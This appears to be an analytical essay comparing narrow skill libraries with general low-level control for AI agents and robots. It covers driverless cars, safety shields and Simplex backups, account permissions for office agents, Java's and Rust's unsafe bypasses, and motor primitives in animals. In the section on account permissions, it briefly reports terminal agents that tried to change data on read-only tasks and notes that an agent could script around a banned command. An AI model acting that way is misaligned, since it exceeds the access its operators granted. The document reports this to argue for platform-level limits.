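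On this evidence, Waymo's cars are considerably safer than human drivers on the roads where the company operates them. Their incomplete set of responses to unusual events hasn't prevented this, because most crashes happen in ordinary driving, where the cars do well. Cars can therefore have a good safety record even if they often fail to complete rare tasks.

Crash rates measure only part of the harm, however. They don't count the delay when an ambulance waits 40 minutes behind a stalled car. An average over 271 million miles is also little help in assessing a single disaster in which hundreds of cars might block roads at once. The regulator's decision on freeways is therefore compatible with the crash figures, because a service can be safer overall and still respond unacceptably to one kind of hazard.

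### Robots in factories and homes

Factory owners can avoid many rare tasks by arranging the workplace around the robot. A traditional industrial robot repeats a programmed motion while fixtures hold each part in the expected position. If a part jams, the robot can stop and a worker can clear it. This small primitive library with a human fallback works because the owners control most of what the robot encounters.

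A household robot has less protection from surprises. 1X sells a humanoid and offers remote experts to help when it needs them, at a cost that depends on how often owners ask. The San Francisco queue suggests that it also matters how many owners need help at once. Requests to fold unusual clothes would probably arrive at different times, but a faulty software update could leave thousands of robots needing help on the same morning.

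Isola says most current robot intelligence runs on the robot itself, using a model customised to that type of robot. Adding AI is therefore a deliberate engineering decision that takes considerable work. Connecting a language model through a software update would give manufacturers a quicker fallback for tasks their own software doesn't cover, but Isola notes that any loss of reliability matters most where safety is at stake. A manufacturer could, for example, offer the fallback for sorting toys but exclude it from a machine that lifts patients.

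### Whether general products displace narrow ones

One argument for raw control is that competition pushes companies towards it, even if every one of them would prefer a tested library. A customer wants the whole job done, and a product that finishes nine tasks in ten still needs somebody to watch for the tenth. If a rival can attempt all ten, the customer may switch, even if the rival is slightly worse at the common tasks. The narrow product's maker must then add a general primitive or lose business.

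The outcome depends on what refusals and mistakes cost. Suppose a narrow agent attempts 90 of every 100 tasks and makes a mistake on 1% of them. It passes the other ten to a person at $5 each. A general agent attempts all 100 and makes a mistake on 3%. The narrow agent's refusals cost $50 and it makes 0.9 mistakes, while the general agent makes three mistakes. The costs are equal when

$50 + 0.9 × cost of a mistake = 3 × cost of a mistake,

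which gives about $24. If a typical mistake costs less, the general agent is cheaper. If it costs more, the customer does better with the narrow agent and a person for the exceptions.

Some office work falls well below that threshold, since an employee can correct a wrong form entry in a few minutes. A wrong payment or a disclosure of medical records may do far more harm. On the road, one serious mistake can outweigh the savings from a very large number of completed trips. Buyers of the same agent may therefore reasonably want to give it different levels of access for different jobs.

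The calculation also assumes that the buyer bears the harm from mistakes. If the harm falls on other people, a company may choose the general product even when it causes more harm overall. Liability and regulation can make the company bear some of the consequences. California's freeway ban did this by withdrawing part of a service. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that the state also took away Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. New state rules set standards for remote staff and let officials order driverless cars out of emergency areas, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

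But regulation does not always favour a system that stops when uncertain. After the power cut, San Francisco officials complained that stopped cars had burdened first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times during the emergency, and that someone waited 53 minutes for a representative. If a regulator penalises both unsafe movement and obstructive stopping, a company has a reason to cover more situations. It can do so by improving the car or the remote service, without allowing remote driving.

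Waymo's market is evidence against a simple version of the competitive argument. Human taxi drivers can go to more places and handle more kinds of exceptions, yet by February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Passengers can use a driverless car for the journeys it handles well and another service for the rest. Narrow products survive more easily where customers can separate tasks in this way. An insurance claim is harder to split between programs, because failure at the last step may leave the whole claim unfinished.

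Anthropic's product history supports the argument more strongly, since the company cited wider access to software as a reason for moving beyond specialized tools. But its later browser tool and skills suggest that customers want reliability on common work as well as access to everything else. None of these cases shows how many customers left a narrow product because it lacked a general fallback, which is the most important missing evidence for the competitive argument.

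### Demand that leaves no record

Public records cover visible incidents better than missing abilities. A crash can produce a report, whereas a passenger who wants to travel outside Waymo's service area just books another ride. Crash reports also don't show how long a car obstructed traffic. Waymo declined to give San Francisco officials that information at a hearing in March 2026. State regulators had also asked about the stalled cars in January, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company did not provide a count.

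Software companies publish success stories from customers whose tasks their products can handle, so a business that tried an agent on an old accounting program and gave up is unlikely to appear in one. Another business may never try because it knows its program has no API. Neither would leave a failed call in the log of a narrow tool catalogue, just as owners who stop asking their robot to free a wedged drawer would not.

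A general interface can reveal some of this demand, but it also attracts requests that nobody would have made before. To separate the two, a company could ask a random sample of customers to list the work they want done before giving some of them access to it. The company could then compare the lists with what each group brings to the agent, and count the tasks that customers had already wanted but never submitted.

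## Low-level access with limits placed outside the library

A company that broadens an agent's access to meet such demand still needs to limit the damage the agent can do. One proposal is to move the limits out of the library and into a separate layer that checks each command before it takes effect. The high-level policy can send any command but cannot change this layer. The kitchen robot could then make motions that nobody had programmed, but the layer would block any command that would put its hand in the gas flame.

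If each primitive keeps the system in safe states, any sequence of them does too. A layer beneath the policy can enforce the same condition on every command, whether or not a primitive produced it. A reviewer still couldn't list all the motions the robot might make, but could rule some out.

### Shields that replace unsafe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built such a layer for systems that learn by trial and error. They call it a shield and adapted the idea from earlier work by Bloem and others. Their example is a controller for a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds.

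An engineer writes these rules in a formal language and adds a rough model of how the tank behaves. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the tank's behavior is always the worst the model allows. The program finds every state from which the controller can keep following the rules forever. During operation, the shield lets an action through if it leads to one of these states and otherwise substitutes an action that does.

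The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would break no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may flow in and none out, so the tank could fill completely. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

In another version, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. The policy can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box, so the same shield could sit beneath a fixed library, a VLA or a language model with raw control.

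Robot arms move continuously, so engineers often use a control barrier function instead of a list of states. Let h be the distance between the hand and an obstacle. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ -k × h.

With k = 10 per second, a hand 5 centimetres from the obstacle may approach it at up to 50 centimetres a second, and a hand 1 centimetre away at up to 10. The hand slows as it gets closer and never touches the obstacle. Commands to move away pass unchanged.

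### Simplex and the simple backup controller

The Simplex architecture switches to a backup controller instead of finding a safe substitute for each action. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early report on it. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to upgrade a running control system. Lui Sha set out the broader principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

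A complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the machine. Engineers also build a simple controller and work out its recoverable states, from which it can keep the machine safe indefinitely. A decision module checks the machine at every time step and switches to the simple controller before the machine can leave those states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common rule for when to switch. Engineers shrink the region of recoverable states by the furthest the machine could move in one time step, and the module switches when the machine leaves this smaller region.

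*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. The manoeuvre cannot complete any mission and doesn't need to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about systems that contain large AI models. Because the backup only has to maintain or recover safety, engineers can verify one simple behaviour instead of one for every task.

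### An arm with a forbidden zone and a force limit

Suppose the kitchen robot's policy gets raw control of the arms, subject to two limits. The hand must stay out of a zone around the gas hob, and it must not press on anything with more than 20 newtons. A safety layer checks the arm every hundredth of a second, and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

A hand moving at speed v travels up to 0.01v before the next check and then v²/10 while braking. The layer must therefore start braking when the distance to the zone falls to

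0.01v + v²/10.

The hand needs 3 centimetres to stop from half a metre a second and 11 centimetres from one metre a second. If the policy sends the hand towards the flame at half a metre a second, the hand moves normally until it is 3 centimetres from the zone, and then the backup stops it at the edge. A shield could instead remove only the part of the motion directed at the flame, so that the hand slides along the edge.

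The force limit is harder to enforce. Suppose the worktop pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre that the hand presses into it. The force reaches 20 newtons after 2 millimetres, but a hand arriving at 0.5 metres a second needs 3 centimetres to stop, so braking only once the force sensor registers contact is too late. To stop within 2 millimetres, the hand must have slowed to 0.1 metres a second by the time it touches the worktop. A cushion ten times softer would allow 0.4 metres a second.

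The layer therefore needs the locations of hard surfaces, or it must keep the hand slow everywhere. According to *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), force safety requires reliable contact sensing, controllers that prioritize regulating force, and hard limits while the robot runs.

A limit of this kind still allows useful contact. In *ContactRL* (2025), a robot must touch a person's hand to pass them small objects. With a shield that limits the arm's kinetic energy, measured forces stayed below 10 newtons, compared with a safe limit of 50.

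### Accounts that bound every request

In software, an administrator can limit an agent by creating an account for it with a role that lists the records it may read and those it may change. The agent can then write any request. The platform checks each request against the role, carries it out or refuses it, and records what happened. It does this whether the request came from a narrow tool, a terminal or a script that the agent has just written.

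Bechard and colleagues, who tested agents on ServiceNow and two other office platforms, argue that the platform is a better place to limit an agent's access than a list of permitted terminal commands. In one of their analyses, 97.3% of the terminal agent's calls used a single command that sends web requests. Permitting that command gives the agent access to the whole API, and if an administrator forbids it, the agent can write a short script that does the same thing. The researchers recommend accounts restricted to a role, read-only access for work that only retrieves information, and auditing by the platform.

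They also recommend running the agent in an isolated container whose only network connection is to the platform. A separate program would hold the password and attach it to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees it. They did not do this in their own experiments, and they ran no tests in which somebody tried to misuse the agent, so their case for permissions is based on argument rather than experimental results.

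Some of their other data suggest what permissions could achieve. In nine attempts, terminal agents tried to change data although the task asked only for information. A read-only account would have blocked all of these changes. But somebody has to decide before each task whether it needs only read access, and an agent that handles mixed requests may need both read and write access.

Bechard and colleagues concede that narrow tools with fixed fields have advantages for permission control and auditing, because an auditor does not have to interpret terminal commands. But they also found that a narrow catalogue sometimes pushed actions into a form that was harder to audit.

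Permissions usually do little to ensure that a permitted action is sensible. An account that may pay suppliers can pay the wrong supplier. As with repeated pushes, a cap on each payment works only if the platform also tracks the total. The role limits the worst possible damage, but that damage may still be serious if the job requires broad access.

### Filters that misread the scene

Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee holds only if their model of the environment is right. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres might add 9 litres and flood the room. An engineer can measure the flow into a tank, but a robot in a kitchen has to work out from its cameras which things are dangerous and where they are.

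*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter called AEGIS between a VLA and a simulated arm. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. Other software locates that object and draws an ellipsoid around it. A control barrier function then keeps the hand, which has its own ellipsoid, from touching the object.

Over 1,600 trials with obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 17% to 69%. The mathematics guarantees that the hand will not hit an obstacle if the system has identified and measured it correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions in the remaining 31% of trials to misidentified objects, wrong positions and ellipsoids that were too small. The filter also guarded only the hand, so other parts of the arm could still hit things.

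Protection varied greatly from task to task. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) compared AEGIS with its own, newer method on eight of the same set-ups. AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of trials, depending on the set-up, and the newer method in 46% to 100%. The newer method raised the rate from 32% to 100% in one set-up but lowered it from 78% to 46% in another. A designer could not tell from the averages, 75% for AEGIS and 84% for the newer method, which tasks were dangerous.

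The right limit can also depend on what the robot might hit. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, used limits on the energy of an impact. The last column below gives the speed at which an assumed moving mass of 2 kilograms would reach each limit.

| Body part | Energy limit | Speed of a 2 kg mass |
|---|---|---|
| Hand that is free to move | 0.265 joules | 51 cm per second |
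| Hand that the robot could trap | 0.014 joules | 12 cm per second |
| Eye | 0.001 joules | 3 cm per second |

A filter that cannot distinguish these cases has to apply the strictest limit to all of them. Ten metres of hand movement would then take more than five minutes instead of about 20 seconds.

Berman and colleagues end Anthropic's robotics study by calling for better ways to grant physical access "with clear limits", so that a system can affect certain objects and not others. Such limits would work like the permissions of a software account, but they would require even more recognition, because a robot has to identify a forbidden object that may be partly hidden, while a software platform can look up exactly which record a request concerns. They also argue that evaluations should treat the level of access as a core part of the system, since a small change in tools can greatly change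 what a model can do.

### How a filter can recreate the coverage gap

Römer and colleagues' filter slows the arm without changing its path. Before each small piece of motion, it checks that the arm could still stop along that path before a harmful impact, allowing for the furthest a person could move in the meantime. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed. The design is close to Simplex, with stopping as the simple controller.

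They tested it on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork in the mouth of a printed face. The learned policies completed 79% of trials without the filter and 80% with it. Every unfiltered trial broke a safety limit, and no filtered trial did. The limits were strict. In the sorting task, for example, the arm broke the limit if it was still moving when the person's hand could have reached it, even without contact.

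The braking filter barely reduced the number of tasks these policies completed, but a control barrier function, which steered the arm aside, did much worse. With it, the policies completed 43% of sorting trials, compared with 80% with the braking filter. In simulation, they averaged 4% over three tasks, compared with 69% and 72% with two versions of the braking filter. The arm avoided the person but ended up in positions absent from the policy's training data, and often could not recover.

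Braking doesn't help if a fixed object blocks the path, because the arm stops and stays there. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this with a real arm and an obstacle on the direct route to the goal. The table gives the results for the VLA π0.5. Each figure is based on 20 trials.

| Set-up | Sponge put in basket | Drawer closed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter (every trial had a collision) | 30% | 45% |
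| Filter, ordinary demonstrations | 5% | 5% |
| Filter, demonstrations along varied paths | 65% | 75% |
| Filter, demonstrations of going around obstacles | 75% | 90% |

With ordinary training, the filter prevented the collisions but also nearly all the successes. The last three rows used the same number of demonstrations, so the success rate recovered because of the variety in the demonstrations. A second VLA lost less and still completed 40% of trials on each task with the filter and ordinary training. The arm was physically able to do both tasks within the limits, so the drop in success came from the policy. Designers can fix this with better training, without changing the limits.

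Other gaps come from the limit itself. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that spills a bag's contents if it lifts the bag. One filter, which takes over whenever its estimate of the danger crosses a threshold, kept the bag lowest but allowed hardly any movement along the table. A smoother filter is meant to leave the robot more control near the boundary. Neither kind of filter can help with a task that requires crossing the boundary. For example, the kitchen robot can't open the stuck jar with its bare hand under its 20-newton limit, however good its plan is.

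Each such failure gives the owner a reason to raise the limit, just as each uncovered task gave the designer a reason to extend the library. The pressure to loosen the safety layer may be weaker than the pressure to extend the library, because one force limit permits many tasks that would each have needed a primitive. But raising the limit to 70 newtons for jars also raises it for fingers, unless the safety layer can tell the two apart.

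### Whether hazards are easier to list than tasks

The proposal assumes that engineers can list what must not happen more completely than they can list what the robot should do. But hazards, like tasks, include many rare cases, and a kitchen contains knives, boiling oil, glass, bleach and pets. A robot can obey its force and workspace limits while putting a metal bowl in the microwave. No limit on the robot's commands can prevent the harder case raised in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), in which a person runs into a robot that is standing still.

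Defenders of the proposal can reply that hazards may be fewer and more stable than tasks, because many different accidents do harm in the same few ways. The same review notes that safety limits usually apply to forces, speeds, accelerations, energy or regions of space. A limit on impact energy covers a spoon, a chair leg, the robot's own elbow and any object that nobody thought to list. A new task requires a new limit only if it brings a new way of doing harm.

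Huang and colleagues' experiment supports this reply for one hazard, collisions. The filter's rule about distance carried over to new scenes better than learned avoidance did. When they replaced the obstacles with ones of new sizes, types and positions, the filtered arm still had no collisions. Policies trained on varied demonstrations but used without a filter did much worse after the change. On the sponge task, their share of trials without a collision fell from 80% to 50% with one kind of training and from 65% to 35% with the other.

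The filtered arm had no collisions in 240 trials with familiar obstacles, but a sample of that size is still compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 80. The researchers also chose the hazard and put it in view of the cameras. In a real kitchen, the system would first have to notice the hazard, and AEGIS failed at that step.

Physical limits are also less settled than a short list suggests. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that most of the contact limits in the main standard for robots working beside people are preliminary. Thresholds also vary with the shape of the object. In one study, the impact threshold at the shoulder muscle was about 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 for a cylinder. New hardware can add hazards even when the tasks stay the same. Hands with several fingers, for example, can pinch and crush, and the survey found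 no standard for those hazards.

The record of driverless cars suggests that some kinds of hazard are easier to guard against than others. Waymo's cars avoid collisions very well in a wide range of situations, yet they have repeatedly entered closed lanes and passed stopped school buses. Every collision involves two objects in the same place, which a car can detect from positions and speeds. A closed lane is a hazard only because people have declared it closed, which they can do in many ways. Hazards that depend on such rules may have as many rare forms as tasks do.

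Engineers could list what is permitted instead of listing hazards, as a software role does. The kitchen robot might be allowed to touch only objects that it recognises and that its owner has approved. An unlisted hazard would then be off limits by default, but so would an unlisted object that a rare task requires. The robot would have to stop and ask a person, so the full coverage gap would return.

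Even a hazard list that is much more complete than a task library may not be complete enough, because a missing task is a nuisance, while a missing hazard could injure someone. Suppose 1,000 robots each receive 20 requests a day, and one request in 100 involves a serious hazard. If the library covers 80% of requests, the robots turn down 4,000 a day. If the safety layer catches 99% of the hazards, it still misses two a day.

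A manufacturer could use records from its own robots to test whether hazards are easier to list than tasks. It would sort requests by kind of task, sort accidents and near misses by kind of hazard, and apply the Good-Turing estimate to both. If 20% of requests but only 1% of incidents were the only one of their kind, hazards would be much easier to list. Each kind of hazard would have to be narrow enough for a single limit to prevent, because categories as broad as "burns" would make almost any list look complete. The manufacturer would also need to record incidents that caused no damage, since serious accidents alone would be too few for a reliable estimate.

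## Longer records from programming languages and animal movement

AI systems with primitive libraries are too new to show whether a way around a library persists after the library improves, but programming languages and animal movement offer longer records. Java and Rust restrict what ordinary code can do to a computer's memory, but each also includes a bypass, and anyone can count its uses in published code. In animals, the spinal cord seems to hold a small set of ready-made movement patterns, and some primates have nerve fibres that bypass them.

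### Java's internal bypass

Java programs run on a virtual machine, a layer of software that checks what they do with memory. If a program asks for the eleventh item in a ten-item list, the machine reports an error instead of reading whatever lies past the end. The checks slow programs somewhat and rule out some operations.

In 2002, Java's developers added a class (a named bundle of functions) called sun.misc.Unsafe for their own use. Of the class's 87 functions, 79 access memory, according to *JEP 471* (Pressler and Buckley, 2024), a formal proposal for changing Java. The developers assumed that only Java's own code would call these functions, that this code would make every safety check first, and that safe replacements would eventually follow. But Java had no way to stop other programmers from using the class, and many of them wanted the extra speed and power.

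*Use at Your Own Risk*, by Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues, describes how calls to Unsafe can go wrong. One call can store an integer where the program expects a reference to an object, and the program then uses that integer as an address and accesses an arbitrary place in memory. Another can crash the whole virtual machine by freeing memory at a protected address, whereas ordinary Java would report an error that the program could handle.

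A 2015 search of Maven Central, the largest public store of Java software, covered 86,479 packages of compiled code. Only 817 packages, about 1%, called Unsafe directly, but 25% depended on it directly or through other packages. Among the 47,127 packages that listed their dependencies, about 45% depended on it in one of these ways. These shares may be too high because a package may not use every dependency it lists, but the search also missed programs that reach Unsafe indirectly to avoid naming it.

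A small group of specialists therefore used the low-level access, and far more programmers relied on their work, often without knowing it. This resembles a robot company in which a few engineers use raw control to write primitives and everyone else calls those primitives.

### What programmers used it for

Mastrangelo and colleagues identified 14 purposes. Six of them show the range:

| Purpose | Packages using Unsafe this way | Packages depending on those |
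|---|---|---|
| Making one thread's changes visible to others | 198 | 9,795 |
| Creating an object without running its set-up code | 88 | 14,794 |
| Changing a value in one indivisible step | 84 | 10,259 |
| Processing bytes eight at a time | 44 | 12,274 |
| Building very large arrays outside Java's managed memory | 12 | 487 |
| Measuring how much memory an object takes up | 4 | 3,003 |

Only four packages used Unsafe to measure objects, but about 3,000 others depended on them. Counting only direct uses would have made this purpose look negligible.

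Much of the demand was for speed. Java already offered other, often slower, ways to achieve at least five of the 14 purposes, including indivisible changes. Other uses went beyond what the standard library allowed. For example, an ordinary Java array can hold only about two billion elements, so programmers who needed a larger one built it with Unsafe.

Pressler and Buckley report that programmers copied calls to Unsafe from online forums without needing them, and that some calls made programs slower by preventing the virtual machine from optimising the code. The amount of use therefore overstates the need for Unsafe. Similarly, software agents that make most of their calls through a general command tool may not need it for all of them.

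### Withdrawing the bypass

Java's developers chose to build replacements for the Unsafe bypass before closing it. *The Secret History and Tragic Fate of sun.misc.Unsafe* (Reinhold, 2015) explained the plan to leave Unsafe reachable in the meantime. The first major replacement came in 2017 and covers memory that the virtual machine manages. It identifies data by name and type, where Unsafe uses a bare position in memory, so the virtual machine can check each access. The second came in JDK 22, one of Java's standard releases, and covers memory that the virtual machine does not manage.

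The withdrawal itself has several steps, which Pressler and Buckley (2024) updated in *JEP 498*:

| Step for the memory functions | Release |
|---|---|
| Warn programmers when they compile code that uses them | JDK 23 |
| Warn users when a running program calls them | JDK 24 |
| Stop such calls with an error by default | Planned for JDK 26 or later |
| Remove the functions | Planned for after JDK 26 |

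Oracle's Java team expected the errors to begin with JDK 26 (Inside Java, 2025), but in late 2026 the default was still a warning. None of the nine features InfoQ (2026) lists for JDK 27 concerns Unsafe, nor do any it names for JDK 28. The bypass is thus still available nine years after its first major replacement arrived.

One obstacle is that many libraries have to run on old versions of Java. According to a complaint filed with OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, the warnings leave their maintainers with no good option because part of the replacement is available only in JDK 22 and later. The complaint predicts that most applications will switch the warnings off.

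Java's developers have found it much easier to remove functions that few people used. In JDK 11, they removed one for loading code without security checks, having already supplied a replacement, and Pressler and Buckley saw very little effect from this and similar removals. In the 2015 study, only 294 packages depended on that use of Unsafe, the fewest for any of the 14 purposes. If designers of AI systems add a general primitive as a temporary measure, it may likewise become harder to remove with every saved skill that calls it.

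The replacement has also become faster. Minborg (2026), in *Allocating Off-Heap Memory*, reports that JDK 28 will keep 64-byte blocks of memory ready for small temporary requests. On one Mac, reserving five bytes took 1.1 nanoseconds instead of 15.9. JDK 28 handles requests too large for a block as before, and reserving 100 bytes still took about 19 nanoseconds. But in one test run, over 99.99% of the temporary memory areas that held any data used less than 64 bytes, so the small blocks covered nearly all of them. Minborg compares the replacement only with its own earlier version, not with Unsafe.

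### What still needs low-level access

Java's developers decided not to replace everything Unsafe can do. Some programs use Unsafe to write a number at a given position inside an object, whatever type of data belongs there. Others use it to read array elements in random order without checking that each position exists. Pressler and Buckley argue that a standard interface need not support either practice, and that the gain in safety is worth a small loss of speed in the second case. Part of the gap therefore closed because the developers ruled out some tasks, which measuring the library's growth would not show.

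Only one function of the bypass will stay for now. It creates an object without running the object's set-up code, which some programs need to do to rebuild objects from saved data. This was the purpose with the most dependent packages in 2015. The need is hard to meet because the objects can belong to classes that Java's own developers have never seen, and Pressler and Buckley call a standard replacement a long-term project.

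Other low-level access is now available through the newer interface, which can call C functions, including those that reserve and free memory by hand. A wrong call can still crash the program. nipafx's *JDK 24 Prepares Restricted Native Access* explains that these restricted operations now trigger a warning unless whoever runs the application has enabled them for a particular part of the program. Java will later block them by default, following a policy that Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023) call *Integrity by Default*.

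Most importantly, the new rules require an application's owner to agree before a library can bypass the checks. With Unsafe, a library's author could bypass them in every application that used the library, and the owner might never find out. An AI company could arrange access in the same way, by letting a robot's owner or an office administrator enable a general primitive for one kind of job.

### Rust's marked exceptions

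Rust, a newer language, included an official bypass from the start. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable form, rejects any code that it cannot verify follows strict rules about sharing memory. Some correct programs fail this test. For example, a programmer may want to split a list in two and let different parts of the program change each half. This is safe because the halves do not overlap, but the compiler cannot verify that by itself.

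The programmer can put the necessary lines inside a block marked "unsafe". The block permits a few extra operations, such as following a raw memory address or calling a function that is safe only under certain conditions, while the compiler's other checks still apply. The programmer then wraps the block in an ordinary function that checks its inputs, and other code can call that function without using "unsafe". A reviewer can find every such block by searching for the word.

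Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues examined more than 30,000 published packages in *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (2020). They found that 76.4% contained no unsafe code, and that unsafe code made up at most a tenth of the code in 92.3% of all packages. Most unsafe code was simple and well contained, but programmers used it extensively to connect Rust with other languages. Rust's compiler cannot check code written in C, so programmers would still need unsafe code to call C even if they had a better set of Rust functions.

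*Unsafe Rust in the Wild* (2024), a later count by the Rust Foundation, found the `unsafe` keyword in 19.1% of about 127,000 packages. It also found that 34.4% of packages directly call a package that uses the keyword. Most uses were again calls to code in other languages. The earlier count used different methods, so the fall from 23.6% to 19.1% may not be a real decline. Although the number of packages had roughly quadrupled, close to a fifth still needed the bypass.

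### How far the comparison with programming goes

Most Rust packages do not use "unsafe", even though any programmer can write it, and only about 1% of Java packages called Unsafe directly. This is evidence against the idea that if designers allow any low-level access, it will largely replace the restricted operations.

But a Rust programmer writes an unsafe block once, colleagues can review it, and every later call runs the same code. An agent with a terminal may write a new command for each task, and a robot under raw control may make a motion that nobody has seen before. The comparison fits better when the AI system uses low-level access only to build a new primitive, which somebody tests before it enters the library.

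Programmers can combine the safe operations of Java or Rust to compute anything a computer can compute, given enough time and memory. They need to bypass those operations for speed, for control over memory layout and for contact with the world outside the language. No similar result guarantees that a kitchen robot can open every jar by combining five skills.

A programmer who avoids unsafe code may lose a few nanoseconds per operation, while a robot without a suitable primitive may be unable to complete its task.

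### Ready-made movements in the spinal cord

An animal's brain would face a very large problem if it had to work out the activity of every muscle separately for each movement. One proposal is that the nervous system instead combines a small number of motor primitives, which are ready-made patterns of force or muscle activity.

Some of the best evidence comes from frogs whose spinal cords were disconnected from the brain. Researchers stimulated a spot in the cord and measured the force at the ankle with the leg held in different positions. The forces often pointed towards a single resting position, and different spots produced only a few types of force pattern. *Linear Combinations of Primitives in Vertebrate Motor Control* (Mussa-Ivaldi, Giszter and Bizzi, 1994) reports that stimulating two spots at once produced a force close to the sum of the forces each spot produced alone. The spinal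 cord could therefore, in principle, generate many movements by mixing a few patterns.

Muscle recordings support the same conclusion. A muscle synergy is a group of muscles that become active together in a fixed pattern. D'Avella, Saltiel and Bizzi recorded muscle activity in frogs kicking in different directions (*Combinations of Muscle Synergies in the Construction of a Natural Motor Behavior*, 2003). Three synergies, combined with varying strength and timing, accounted for the range of muscle activity.

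### A direct route to the muscles in some primates

In many mammals, the motor cortex, the brain area most directly involved in voluntary movement, controls muscles only through circuits in the spinal cord. Some primates also have cortical cells that connect directly to motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscles contract.

Rathelot and Strick (2009), in *Subdivisions of Primary Motor Cortex Based on Cortico-Motoneuronal Cells*, traced these connections in rhesus monkeys. They injected rabies virus into single muscles of the shoulder, elbow or fingers. The virus travels backwards along nerve cells and crosses from one to the next, so it marked the cortical cells with direct connections. These cells lay in the rear part of the motor cortex. The front part had none. They call the front part the "old" motor cortex because it resembles the standard arrangement in many mammals. They argue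 that the rear, "new" part lets the brain bypass spinal mechanisms and create the novel patterns that highly skilled movements need.

In *The Functional Organization of the Motor System in the Monkey*, Lawrence and Kuypers (1968) described monkeys in which they had cut the tracts containing these fibres on both sides. The monkeys recovered the ability to walk and climb but never regained independent movement of their fingers. The tracts also carry fibres that end on spinal circuits, so the loss cannot be attributed to the direct connections alone.

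Here evolution seems to have added raw control for tasks that the old library handled badly. However, a single direct cell usually influences several muscles, so even this route does not give the brain separate control for each muscle. The spinal circuits also remain in use. The closest engineering equivalent is a robot that keeps its primitives and adds a lower-level command for fine adjustments, such as the single-step action that Nasiriany and colleagues' robot used to insert a peg.

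### Virtual surgery

*Differences in Adaptation Rates after Virtual Surgeries Provide Direct Evidence for Modularity* (Berger, Gentner and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of whether people depend on synergies. Volunteers moved an object on a screen by tensing their arm muscles. A computer calculated the force on the object from the muscles' recorded activity, so the researchers could change each muscle's effect on the object as if a surgeon had moved its tendons.

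An invented arm with four muscles shows the idea. Before surgery, the muscles pull right, left, forward and back. The person has four synergies, each of which activates two neighbouring muscles equally: right and forward, left and back, right and back, or left and forward. Two surgeries make the muscles pull along the four diagonals but assign the diagonals differently:

| Muscle's original pull | After compatible surgery | After incompatible surgery |
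|---|---|---|
| Right | Forward and right | Forward and right |
| Left | Back and left | Forward and left |
| Forward | Forward and left | Back and right |
| Back | Back and right | Back and left |

After the compatible surgery, the four synergies push forward, back, right and left, so the person can reach every target by combining them in a new way. After the incompatible surgery, one synergy pushes right, another pushes left, and in the other two the muscles cancel each other out. No mixture of the synergies can move the object forward, but the person can still do it by activating the original "right" and "left" muscles together.

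In the real experiment, Berger and colleagues identified each volunteer's synergies and then designed both types of surgery around them. The volunteers adapted much more slowly after incompatible surgeries. Both types required similar changes in muscle activity, so they should have been about equally hard if the brain controlled each muscle independently.

The incompatible surgery leaves a gap that no combination of the person's existing synergies can fill, but the task is still physically possible. In a later experiment, *Task Space Exploration Improves Adaptation after Incompatible Virtual Surgeries* (2022), Berger, Borzelli and d'Avella gave volunteers more time to explore during each attempt. Their success improved, which suggests that people can learn new synergies. Low-level flexibility was available but slow to use, much as robots with only raw actions struggled to learn tasks that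 were easy with ready-made skills.

### Whether synergies are real units

Synergies may be a convenient description of muscle activity rather than units that the nervous system uses. *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies of Neural Origin* (Kutch and Valero-Cuevas, 2012) used cadavers and computer models to show that a limb's mechanics force its muscles to change length in related ways. Even if each muscle independently resisted being stretched, recordings would show groups of muscles acting together. Finding a small number of patterns in the data is therefore weak evidence of a small library in the spinal cord.

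Virtual surgery partly addresses this objection, because it tests how people learn instead of relying only on patterns in their muscle activity. But slow learning could also come from habit. In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012) had people control a simulated wrist and then made one muscle useless. The volunteers increased the activity of all their muscles instead of relying on the useful ones. Someone who has used the same muscle combinations for decades may keep using them even if no circuit enforces them.

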